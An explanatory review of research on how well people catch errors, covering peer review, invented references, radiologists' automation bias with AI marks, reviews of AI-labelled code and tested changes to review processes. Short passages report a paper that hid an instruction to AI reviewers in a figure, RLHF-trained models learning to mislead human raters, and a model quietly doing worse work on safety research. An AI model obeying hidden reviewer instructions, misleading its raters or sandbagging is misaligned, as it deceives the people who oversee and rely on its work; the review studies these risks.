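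Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed a larger trial in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. The researchers randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training, and sent them all the same three papers over the course of the study. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review, reports that each paper contained nine major and five minor errors. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, and they found an average of 2.6 to 3 of the major errors, about a third at most.

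Training helped a little at first. The two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors in the paper they read soon afterwards, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Six months later, the benefit was no longer clear. The trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection (92% and 84%, compared with 76%). All the papers were faulty, so there is no false-alarm rate, and we can't tell whether training made reviewers better at recognising errors or more willing to criticise. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports. The results varied a lot between trials, so a modest effect is still possible.

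Reviewers may also notice errors they don't report. One reviewer in a BMJ experiment later wrote to Times Higher Education that they had told the journal the paper had several fatal flaws, listed three and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more. The researchers would have counted every other error as missed. A reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking, so the averages probably understate what reviewers can find.

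This doesn't explain why reviewers who recommended acceptance missed so many errors. In the study by Baxt and colleagues, they found only 17% of the major errors, while those who recommended rejection found 39%. When a review of an AI-written report needs to list every problem, the instructions should specify this, because people asked for a verdict may stop once they reach one.

### References that don't exist

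An invented reference is a simple example of an error that reviewers can't detect from the page alone. It often combines a real researcher's name and a real journal with a plausible title, so it can look normal even to a careful reader. Looking it up takes only a minute or two, but a reviewer has to decide to do so.

Many invented references have passed expert readers. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two leading computer science conferences, had at least two references that were probably invented. We can't assume that a person read every one of these papers closely, because some reviewers hand the job to an AI system. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a paper whose figure contained a nearly invisible instruction to any AI reviewer.

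The problem has grown quickly in medicine too. Retraction Watch reports an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. About one in 2,828 papers from 2023 cited a paper that didn't exist. That rose to one in 458 for 2025 and one in 277 for the first seven weeks of 2026. The researchers used AI to distinguish invented references from badly formatted ones, so the exact rates are uncertain, but formatting mistakes alone are unlikely to explain a tenfold rise.

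People who check references as part of their job can miss faulty ones in their own work. In May 2026 the two editors and the deputy editor of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial with 31 references. At least nine cited articles that don't exist or gave the wrong journal or authors. The publisher retracted the editorial in November, after the three couldn't explain how the faulty references got there. Invented references are a common sign of AI writing, but it isn't certain that an AI system produced these.

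Checking references by hand takes much of the time available for a review. Reviewers in the BMJ trial spent nearly two hours on a paper. If it takes two minutes to look up a reference, checking a list of 31 would take more than half of that time. A program can do this faster, since it only has to search a database for a matching title and author.

Checking whether a real source supports the claim is much harder. A report might say that a drug helps patients in general and cite a trial that found a benefit only in those under 50. The reviewer has to open the source, find the right passage and compare it with the sentence in the report. Eye tracking limited to the report would show only that the reviewer read the sentence and perhaps glanced at the citation. To study this kind of checking, researchers would also need to record which sources people open and which passages they read.

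## How AI labels, marks and suggestions change inspection

Most reviewers do not have time to check every source or trace every line, so some use an AI system that marks suspicious places or suggests a verdict. Others see only a label saying that an AI system produced the work they are checking. Both kinds of information can change where reviewers look and what they decide. The evidence on marks comes mostly from radiology, and the evidence on labels from small studies of programmers.

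### Marks on mammograms and chest X-rays

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) reports on 12 breast-screening radiologists who read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists read the mammograms with and without an AI system that gives regions a suspicion score from 1 to 100.

| Average | Without AI | With AI |
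|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Share of the breast covered | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time fixating on the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Time until first look at the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Total reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. A radiologist who guessed would score 0.5. The radiologists put about 7 in 100 such pairs in the wrong order without AI, and about 3 in 100 with it.

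The changes in sensitivity (p = 0.06) and specificity (p = 0.46) were not statistically significant. This is consistent with the AUC result, because the AUC uses the whole range of ratings, while sensitivity and specificity depend on a single cut-off. Taken at face value, the sensitivity and specificity figures imply that discriminability (d′) rose from about 2.1 to 2.5 and the decision criterion barely changed. The radiologists seem to have become better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, not just more willing to report it.

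With AI, the radiologists looked at about a seventh less of the breast and spent an extra second on the lesion, in roughly the same total time. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search. But the radiologists didn't reach the lesion any sooner, so the AI probably helped them more with judging the lesion than with finding it.

These averages combine the cancers the AI system marked with any it missed. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the researchers were concerned that AI recommendations could draw the eyes towards marked areas and so encourage automation bias. Automation bias means accepting an automated suggestion despite one's own evidence against it.

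*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, found that marks increased rather than reduced how much of the lungs radiologists covered. Three radiologists read 180 X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. They believed that an AI system had drawn boxes on the images, but the researchers had placed them. On the 96 X-rays where a box correctly marked the lesion, the radiologists first looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer than without boxes. They also covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs and took 4.9 seconds longer overall.

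The radiologists knew that the supposed AI system missed one lesion in five, which gave them a good reason to search outside the boxes. They also read every X-ray with boxes first and without boxes at least two weeks later, so they may simply have been quicker the second time. Three radiologists are too few to justify a more detailed explanation of the difference from mammography.

The researchers left 24 lesions without a box and put false boxes on 12 healthy X-rays. The accuracy counts below are calculated from the study's published percentages.

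| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed lesions found, of 96: with boxes | 80 | 95 | 82 |
| Boxed lesions found, of 96: without boxes | 67 | 79 | 61 |
| Unboxed lesions found, of 24: with boxes | 17 | 2 | 13 |
| Unboxed lesions found, of 24: without boxes | 14 | 16 | 11 |
| Falsely boxed healthy X-rays passed, of 12: with boxes | 11 | 2 | 10 |
| Falsely boxed healthy X-rays passed, of 12: without boxes | 12 | 7 | 12 |

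Radiologists 1 and 3 found more of both the boxed and the unboxed lesions in the session with boxes. Radiologist 2 found 16 more boxed lesions but 14 fewer unboxed ones, a net gain of two. Radiologist 2's answers matched the boxes in 95% of all cases. This radiologist typically spent about 5 seconds on an X-ray with a boxed lesion, compared with 13 to 15 seconds for the other two.

Whether marks help a reader like this depends on how many lesions the AI system finds:

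change in share found = m × g − (1 − m) × h

Here m is the share of lesions that the system marks, g is how much more often the reader finds a marked lesion than without help, and h is how much less often they find an unmarked one. For Radiologist 2, g was 16/96, or 0.17, and h was 14/24, or 0.58. The marks would therefore help this radiologist only if the system found more than about 78% of lesions, and in the study it found 80%. If it found 95%, the share of lesions the radiologist finds would be 13 percentage points higher than without help. If it found 60%, the share would be 13 points lower. This assumes that the radiologist would rely on a poor system as much as on a good one, which is pessimistic if they learn about its mistakes.

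### When the suggestion is wrong

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how wrong suggestions affect radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

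When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the inexperienced, from 81.3% to 24.8% among the moderately experienced, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong.

These falls are differences in accuracy between cases with a correct suggestion and cases with a wrong one, as RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* shows, not between assisted and unassisted reading. Part of each gap may therefore come from correct suggestions raising accuracy. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly by themselves (an invented figure), wrong suggestions would have lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points, not 60. A wrong rating may also be only one step away from the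 right one, so it isn't always a missed cancer. Sánchez adds that the AI's error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) compared mammogram reading with and without AI and tracked the readers' eyes. Ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammogram cases without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with a commercial AI system. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the system failed to mark and 14 healthy cases where it wrongly marked something.

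The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the cancers that the system missed. Experienced readers could usually find these cancers by themselves, but the lack of a mark seems to have led them to overlook or dismiss many.

More surprisingly, readers' specificity on healthy cases with false AI marks rose from 21% to 39%, meaning they raised fewer false alarms with the AI system than without it. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests a reason. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something in one healthy woman's mammogram when they read it alone, but only two did with AI. The system had marked three areas and given them scores of 35 and 10 out of 100. A score of 10 might well have reassured a radiologist who was already worried about one of those areas.

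With AI, the readers reported fewer of the missed cancers and fewer of the healthy cases. We would expect this if they had adopted a stricter decision criterion, perhaps because they waited for the AI to confirm a suspicion. But they always used AI in the second round, so some of the shift could have come from rereading the cases.

### Looking less, or trusting the AI system

Marks could make people miss an unmarked error because a reader who spends more time on marked areas has less time for the rest, as the lower coverage in the study by Gommers and colleagues suggests. This does no harm if the only cancer is in a marked area, and it leaves more time to judge that area, but a cancer elsewhere may be in a part of the image the reader didn't search. Laboratory research is consistent with this. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) links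 early stopping to how relevant people find the cues on a display.

The other possibility is that the reader looks at the unmarked cancer but takes the missing mark as evidence that it is harmless. This can be reasonable. In an invented example, suppose that an AI system marks 90% of cancers and 10% of the harmless spots that a radiologist might worry about. If it leaves a spot unmarked, the odds of cancer fall to a ninth of what they were:

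(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

If an AI system marks 90% of cancers and 10% of harmless spots, the absence of a mark should lower a radiologist's estimate that a spot is cancer from 50% to 10%. In the test set used by Taib and colleagues, however, the system missed 14 of 40 cancers. With the same rate of false marks, the estimate should have fallen only to 28%. A radiologist who assumed the system found 90% of cancers would have dismissed too many suspicious spots.

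Taib and colleagues favour the first explanation. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes their conclusion that readers put less effort into searching when the system failed to mark the right area, and that correct suggestions did not change how they fixated. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without.

That difference seems much too small to explain the result. In a 30-second reading, it is about one fixation fewer, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Either the AI system drew readers' eyes away from the cancers without changing how often they fixated, or most of the additional misses were cancers they looked at but misjudged. An average for the whole mammogram can't distinguish between these. Researchers would need to measure dwell time on each missed cancer and count the search misses and decision misses in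 each round.

Fixations in the study lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 seconds without it. Taib and colleagues report these figures for healthy cases with false marks, while AuntMinnie gives them for the missed cancers. In either case, a difference of 0.02 seconds is unlikely to matter much.

The same study found that readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. Each mark gives readers something to check, so a system that marks more areas to avoid missing cancers will also take more of their time.

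*The message matters* found that the wording of a computer's recommendation affected how many cancers people detected when cancers were rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that people missed fewer targets when they searched a display themselves before seeing the computer's marks.

### What happens outside the laboratory

Experiments on automation bias need many AI errors, so reviewers meet errors more often in them than they would in practice. Large trials give a better idea of the overall effect. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with ordinary screening, and did 44% less reading.

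The trial also counted cancers found between screening rounds, many of which a radiologist might have found earlier. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but this result is good evidence that the AI system's mistakes did not cause many extra misses. The harm from automation bias can be smaller than the benefit of the AI system.

Some harm may appear only when reviewers work without the AI system. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In procedures without AI, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI's marks, but the study had no comparison group,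 and the patients may have differed between the two periods.

The benefits of marks may not carry over to AI systems that give a conclusion with reasons. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, scored 76%, and the others scored 74%. The model scored 92% by itself. The doctors might have asked it the wrong questions or rejected correct advice, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

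Sánchez suggests that the difference comes from how easy the output is to check. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot in a second or two, but checking a diagnosis requires much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation is plausible but untested. It would apply equally to an AI system's claim that a proof is correct or that a change to a program is safe.

Training may not be enough to stop wrong AI suggestions from misleading people. In another trial in the review, 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with suggestions from a language model. Those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect.

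### Telling programmers who wrote the code

Unlike a mark, a label identifying code as AI-written doesn't point to a particular line or propose a verdict, but it can still change what a reviewer looks at. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, tracked people's eyes as they reviewed patches (small changes that fix a problem in a program). Automatic repair tools had produced all the patches, but the researchers labelled some as human-written. When the label attributed a patch to a machine, reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests that accompanied it.

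Reviewers in that study preferred the supposedly human patches, but they were also more comfortable giving a critical task to an automatic repair tool. *Biases and Differences in Code Review* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020) likewise found that reviewers were less likely to accept patches that seemed to come from a machine, when the patches did not differ in quality.

*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could fix code that an AI had actually written. The 28 participants, mostly students, had 20 minutes for each of three Java projects containing faulty code from GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. The researchers told half of them that Copilot had written the code. Of the other 14, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised this.

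The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs and the uninformed group 44.6%. The informed group did better on eight of the 12 bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. They also spent more time fixating (254 seconds per task compared with 207) and reported greater effort.

More careful inspection is only one possible effect of telling people that an AI system wrote the code. The informed group also seems to have used Copilot more often while making repairs (11.2 times per task compared with 6.1, a difference that was not quite significant), perhaps because knowing where the code came from prompted them to ask the same tool for a correction. They could also run the programs, so they didn't have to spot a bug by reading the code in order to fix it. With 14 people in each group and a p-value of 0.04, even the difference in success needs to be replicated.

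The paper is also unclear about where the extra attention went. It concludes that informed participants concentrated more on the comments, which contained the instructions given to Copilot. But it also reports that the ratio of time on code to time on comments was higher in the informed group, which would mean the opposite. The researchers may have inverted the ratio.

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, isolated the effect of the label better. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. Two of the files had sections labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. People had written all of the code, and the researchers varied which participants saw the label on each section, so any difference in gaze had to come from the label rather than the code.

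Participants spent longer fixating on code with the label. The label added about 5 seconds, or a third, to a six-line section that took about 15 seconds without it. The largest increase in the study was about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex section of 25 lines. The label made almost no difference to sections that were quick to read.

The length of participants' saccades didn't change. Khojah and colleagues use saccade length to measure thoroughness, because short jumps suggest reading line by line and long ones suggest skimming. They conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly.

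That conclusion is too strong, because saccade length can't show what participants did with the extra time. Someone who reads a function twice, or stops to think about each line, could be more thorough than someone who reads it once and still make saccades of the same length. The result does suggest that participants weren't skimming either version.

Besides the code's origin, the label included the instructions supposedly given to the AI tool, and the researchers highlighted both the label and the code below it. Fourteen participants used these instructions in their review, some by going back and forth to check whether the code matched them. A similar note about a human programmer's intentions might also have added several seconds.

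Khojah and colleagues planted faults in every file but didn't count how many the participants found, so we don't know whether the extra 15 seconds helped anyone find an error. They had told participants that their performance would not be assessed.

Most participants (20 of 32) said they judged labelled and unlabelled code in the same way. The other 12 changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style and inconsistencies, because they expected fewer logic errors, while those who trusted it less concentrated on logic. A reviewer's beliefs about typical AI mistakes could make them overlook other kinds, as the search goals did when they made radiologists miss a breast mass. One test manager said AI-written code needed less attention because people make more logic errors.

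### Suggestions that nobody looks at

People pay much less attention to AI suggestions when they are writing code themselves. *An Eye for AI* (Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz, 2026) tracked the eyes of 35 professional and student programmers while an AI tool offered suggestions. The programmers never looked at about half of the suggestions. They looked at the rest for an average of about 0.9 seconds and used fewer than a quarter of those, or at most about 12 of every 100 suggestions offered.

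Programmers can sensibly ignore a suggestion that appears while they are typing a line they have already planned. An average over all the suggestions they looked at therefore doesn't show how carefully, if at all, they read the ones they accepted, and safety depends on that. Nine tenths of a second allows for only two to four fixations, which is enough to recognise a familiar line but not to check an unfamiliar function.

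*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Applebaum and colleagues, 2026) addresses accepted suggestions more directly. It presents a way to measure whether students evaluate code completions critically, using their behaviour and attention checks. *Beyond the Prompt*, an eye-tracking study of novices summarising code, found that AI help changed which parts of the code they looked at and how often. AI help may therefore affect inspection even when the person isn't deciding whether to accept AI-written code.

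### Why the results differ

The people in these studies received different information and were doing different jobs, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Radiologists relied too heavily on AI marks, reviewers spent extra time on supposedly AI-written code, and programmers ignored half of the AI suggestions they received.

A busy reader can save effort by accepting a mark or a suggested rating as the answer. The label in the study by Khojah and colleagues gave reviewers only a possible reason to distrust the author, so taking more time was a natural response. A message that an AI reviewer had found no problems in the code would be much more like an unmarked mammogram. Based on the radiology evidence, we should expect that message to make people less likely to find the errors that the AI reviewer missed, although none of these code studies tested it.

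Being given a wrong answer may matter more than where the answer came from. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Labels that don't mention AI can also change where reviewers look. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) gave 37 students six patches to review. Labels described each patch as high or low priority and its author as a senior or junior developer. The students spent longer on the high-priority patches and looked more at the related tests. When the author was labelled senior, they looked more at the relevant parts of the code. Neither label significantly changed how often they judged a patch correctly.

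| Study | What the label changed | Fixation time with and without it | Outcome with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Whether people knew that Copilot wrote the code | 254 s and 207 s per task | 57.7% and 44.6% of bugs fixed |
| Khojah and colleagues | Whether the code seemed AI-written | Up to 60% longer with it | Not scored |
| Yabesi and colleagues | Whether the patch was high or low priority | 271 s and 236 s per patch | 70% and 63% judged correctly (not significant) |

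In the two studies that measured both gaze and accuracy, the group that looked longer was also more accurate, but the difference in accuracy was significant in only one. These results are consistent with a label having a modest benefit or none. In the study by Yabesi and colleagues, 68% of students said priority hadn't affected their decisions, so asking reviewers is a poor way to find out whether a label has changed how they work.

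Any extra caution may also fade as AI-written code becomes normal. In the study by Khojah and colleagues, the label stood out because half of the files didn't have one. A programmer who sees the label on nearly every change can't spend 60% more time on each one, and will probably stop noticing the label.

### Output shaped to win approval

AI developers train many models partly on human judgements. People compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. If raters overlook an error, they may reward it along with the rest of the answer. Over time, this can remove the errors that raters notice and leave the ones they miss.

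Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. Training did not make the models better at the tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for programs. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. Those models are now far out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but developers face the same problem whenever raters can't check an answer fully.

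A model can also do worse work without disclosing it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done this on some safety research.

In most experiments on human checking, a researcher creates the errors, for example by changing a sign or removing a condition, so the errors haven't been selected for their ability to get past a reader. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of a model's errors are obvious and reviewers catch 80% of them, while the other half are subtle and reviewers catch 20%. In an experiment that plants equal numbers of each, reviewers will catch 50% of the errors.

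Now suppose that training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them. A fifth of the obvious errors survive, along with four fifths of the subtle ones, so 80% of the remaining errors are subtle. The same reviewers, checking just as carefully, will catch only

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%

After a second round of the same selection, the reviewers will catch about 24% of the errors. The model now makes about a third as many errors as before training, so its work is still better. But the experiment with planted errors would overestimate the reviewers' ability to catch the remaining ones by a factor of two.

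When a researcher alters one figure in a sound report, the rest of the report may still contradict it, so an attentive reader can notice the error. But a model that makes a mistake may then write an explanation, a comment and a conclusion that agree with it. In the study by Tang and colleagues, 11 of the 28 participants praised the style and readability of Copilot's code, even though the researchers had chosen code that contained bugs.

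Planted errors don't always make checking look too easy. Researchers often choose subtle ones, while real AI errors can be glaring. In the same study, for example, Copilot wrote code to give a lion feathers. Training on automatic tests or formal proofs, where a program decides whether the answer is correct, also puts less pressure on a model to produce output that pleases human readers. So how much the experiments misstate the difficulty of checking depends on how developers trained the model and what kind of work it is doing.

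A more realistic experiment would use errors that the model made and earlier reviewers approved. Researchers could identify these errors later with more extensive tests, a proof assistant or a check of every source, and mix them with sound work of similar length. They could also plant ordinary errors in the same material to measure how much harder the surviving errors are to find. Eye tracking could show whether reviewers tend to skip the surviving errors or look at them and accept them.

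## Which changes to the review process have been tested

Several obvious changes meant to reduce missed errors had little effect when researchers tested them. Most of these tests used X-rays, puzzle pictures or human-written code, but a few recent ones used text or code from AI systems.

### Making reviewers look everywhere

One tested change is to make reviewers look at everything, since they are unlikely to report an error they never look at. Carmody, Nodine and Kundel (1981), in *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning*, describe an earlier trial in which they divided chest X-rays into six sections and had radiologists view the sections separately. The radiologists found no more nodules than they did on whole X-rays, but they raised 37% more false alarms.

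The likely reason is that radiologists judge a doubtful spot by comparing it with normal parts of the same chest. Carmody and colleagues tracked four radiologists' eyes and counted how often they looked from a nodule to somewhere at least 5° away and then back. The radiologists did this for 19% of the nodules they reported with high confidence and 83% of those they reported with low confidence. They also did it for 86% of the nodules they looked at but didn't report, which suggests that they had noticed these nodules and then dismissed them. Each radiologist saw the same ten images six times, so the exact percentages may not apply to new X-rays. But one radiologist in the sectioned trial still made comparisons by switching back and forth between two sections, and raised about as many false alarms as with whole X-rays.

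Controlling what people see can also make them find less. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, asked students to look for Waldo, a character hidden in crowded drawings, when only 10% of the drawings contained him. For some students, software greyed over the drawing and then uncovered it piece by piece in reading order. These students found 59% of the Waldos, while students who saw the whole drawing at once found 71%. The first group could still look back at earlier pieces, but the steady uncovering may have encouraged them to keep moving forward.

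Slowing people down doesn't seem to help by itself. Peltier and Becker describe an experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too quickly. People took longer but were no more accurate, perhaps because they decided as fast as before and then waited to answer.

A code review tool that showed one function at a time would probably do more harm than showing X-rays in sections did, because it would hide defects that reviewers can only spot by reading several parts of the code together.

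### Showing reviewers where they have looked

Eye tracking can also direct reviewers back to places they have already examined. Krupinski and Borah describe a trial in which six radiology residents looked at 40 chest X-rays for 15 seconds each. They then saw each image again, with a circle round every spot they had looked at for more than a second in total. Their performance improved by 16%, because they found more nodules without raising more false alarms. A second look without circles made no difference. Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel also reported a gain of 20% over a second look without circles.

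These circles mainly address decision misses, since they bring readers back to places they studied and then dismissed. In *Perceptual enhancement of pulmonary nodule recognition in chest radiographs*, Krupinski suggests that a circle helps by isolating the area from the rest of the image. Unlike the six sections, a circle leaves the rest of the image visible for comparison.

Showing reviewers their own gaze paths may help only beginners. In *Performance changes in lung nodule detection following perceptual feedback of eye movements*, Donovan, Manning and Crawford showed 20 people their gaze paths and had another 20 look again without feedback. Gaze feedback improved performance by 3.3% overall. Most of this came from first-year radiography students, who improved by 8.4%, while the experts didn't benefit. First-year students who looked again without feedback improved by 5.3%, though this was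 not statistically significant. With five people in each subgroup, we can't tell how much of the students' gain came from the feedback. In the same group's earlier study of wrist fractures, feedback made experts worse.

In 2017, two research groups tested a different kind of feedback, showing people where they had or hadn't looked. This should reduce search misses. Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, ran six experiments in which 109 people looked for a faint shape hidden in a picture. In some experiments, people could press a key to tint the areas they had looked at or the areas they had missed. In one, a grey layer covered each area until they looked at it, which made the search much slower but no more accurate.

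Only one of the six experiments found a benefit. In that experiment, people gave an answer, then saw the ten areas out of 24 that they had looked at the least, and could change their answer. The benefit disappeared when Drew and Williams repeated the experiment with more targets. The ten areas made up about 42% of the picture but contained the target only about 8% of the time. People had usually looked near the target already, so showing them the areas they had neglected couldn't help much.

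Peltier and Becker had equally mixed results. Students found more Waldos (76% compared with 65%) when looking at a grey area uncovered it. But they found fewer (53% compared with 66%) when areas turned grey after they had looked at them, and they gave up after about 19 seconds instead of 30. The grey made students less likely to return to an area, and a crowded drawing often needs a second look. Neither version helped in a search for a T among Ls.

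The 2017 results don't directly contradict the 16% gain, because the circles marked places where people had looked for a long time, while the later feedback mostly showed what they had skipped. The evidence for circles is still weak because it comes from small groups, and experts may not benefit from them. In code, circles would also mark lines that are merely hard to read.

Training people with gaze recordings has also been disappointing. In *An investigation of feed-forward and feedback eye movement training*, people practised clearing rooms in a virtual-reality military exercise and watched replays of their own gaze. Their eye movements changed in ways that suggested a more efficient search, but their performance didn't improve.

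### Checklists

A checklist can prompt reviewers to look for something they wouldn't otherwise consider, as the list of abnormalities did for the breast mass. But the mass was on that list because whoever wrote it had already thought of that problem.

Results for code are less impressive. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, reports that checklists help with complex reviews but may make people worse at simple ones, possibly in part because reviewers have to spend time ruling out irrelevant items. *Less is More* (2022) tested this explanation by comparing a general security checklist, a checklist tailored to the change and a plain instruction to look for security problems. Neither checklist was significantly better than the instruction.

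Checklists may be more useful for finding missing things. A reviewer who reads "Does the code limit failed login attempts?" has a reason to look for a limit, even though nothing on the screen would prompt the question. I know of no trial that tested this on AI-written code.

### Reordering files and marking what has been read

Reviewers can find fewer errors in the last file than in the first, so a better order might help. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) compared alphabetical order with putting the files with the largest changes first. By two ranking measures, the largest-first order placed files that reviewers had commented on closer to the top. But the analysis used past reviews, so it doesn't show that reviewers would find more errors with this order.

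*Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which 29 expert reviewers saw files in a new order. They made 23% more comments than with alphabetical order, though more comments don't necessarily mean more errors found. They were also better at identifying the files that needed attention, with precision up by 13% and recall by 8%.

Changing the order of files may only move attention from one file to another. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which some reviewers read the tests before the code they were testing. These reviewers found more defects in the tests than the others did, and the same share of defects in the code. In a long change, however, moving one file up pushes another down. Grouping related files is more promising, because it could make delocalised defects easier to find without requiring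 more attention. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 66% of reviewers wanted to customise the file order.

Rahman and colleagues also propose marking which files a reviewer has opened, commented on or left untouched, and warning the reviewer if the comments are concentrated in a few files. They leave testing to future work. *Towards debiasing code review support* (2024) describes a guide meant to stop reviewers from skipping files, but only eight people tried the prototypes, in usability tests.

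A list of unopened files should at least prevent the simplest search misses, in which a reviewer never opens the file. It can't show whether the reviewer read an opened file properly. Hiding finished files might also discourage reviewers from returning to them, as the grey layer did in the Waldo drawings. GitHub collapses a file when a reviewer marks it as viewed, so it would be easy to test whether this happens in code review.

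### A second reader

Two people reviewing the same work should miss less than one, but the gain depends on whether they miss the same errors. If each reader misses a share p of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two readers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are independent, they both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, they both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%, so the second reader catches only about a third of the errors the first one misses.

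A second reader also raises false alarms. If each reader objects to 10% of the correct items, at least one will object to 19% if they judge independently, or 14.5% if their judgments have a correlation of 0.5. A team could avoid many of these false alarms by acting only when both readers object, but with independent readers that would raise the share of missed errors from 30% to 51%.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested the use of several readers by asking 475 people to check the accuracy of sentences from Google's Gemini models. Five or six people typically rated each sentence. Individual ratings were correct 75.1% of the time, and majority votes were correct 80.6% of the time. A majority vote of five independent raters with the same accuracy would be correct about 90% of the time, so people must often have made the same mistakes, probably because some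 sentences were hard for everyone to check.

Hults and colleagues suggest giving the second reader a different goal, which might make the two readers less likely to miss the same problems, but these trials didn't test that. For example, one reader could check whether the code does what the request asked for, while the other looks for ways to abuse it.

### Whether to show AI comments before or after the first reading

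An AI system can serve as the second reader, but its comments may influence the person who reads them. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers who did 72 reviews of short programs. The researchers had planted 48 problems across the programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. In some reviews, the developers started with comments from ChatGPT, running GPT-4.

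Reviewers found a median of 50% of the planted problems with or without the AI comments, even though the AI comments alone covered an average of 42%. Reviewers who saw the comments should have found about 71% if they had searched as well as usual and the AI's misses had been independent of theirs. Instead, they mostly focused on the lines the AI had mentioned and found few of the remaining problems. Their findings also overlapped more, with comments on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for the unaided reviews. Showing everyone the same AI review can therefore make a second human reader less useful.

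The AI comments didn't save time either. Reviews averaged 56 minutes with them and 42 without, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even when reviewers had comments covering every planted problem, they took 57 minutes, because they had to understand the comments and check them against the code. Current systems would find more of the problems, but people would still need to check the comments.

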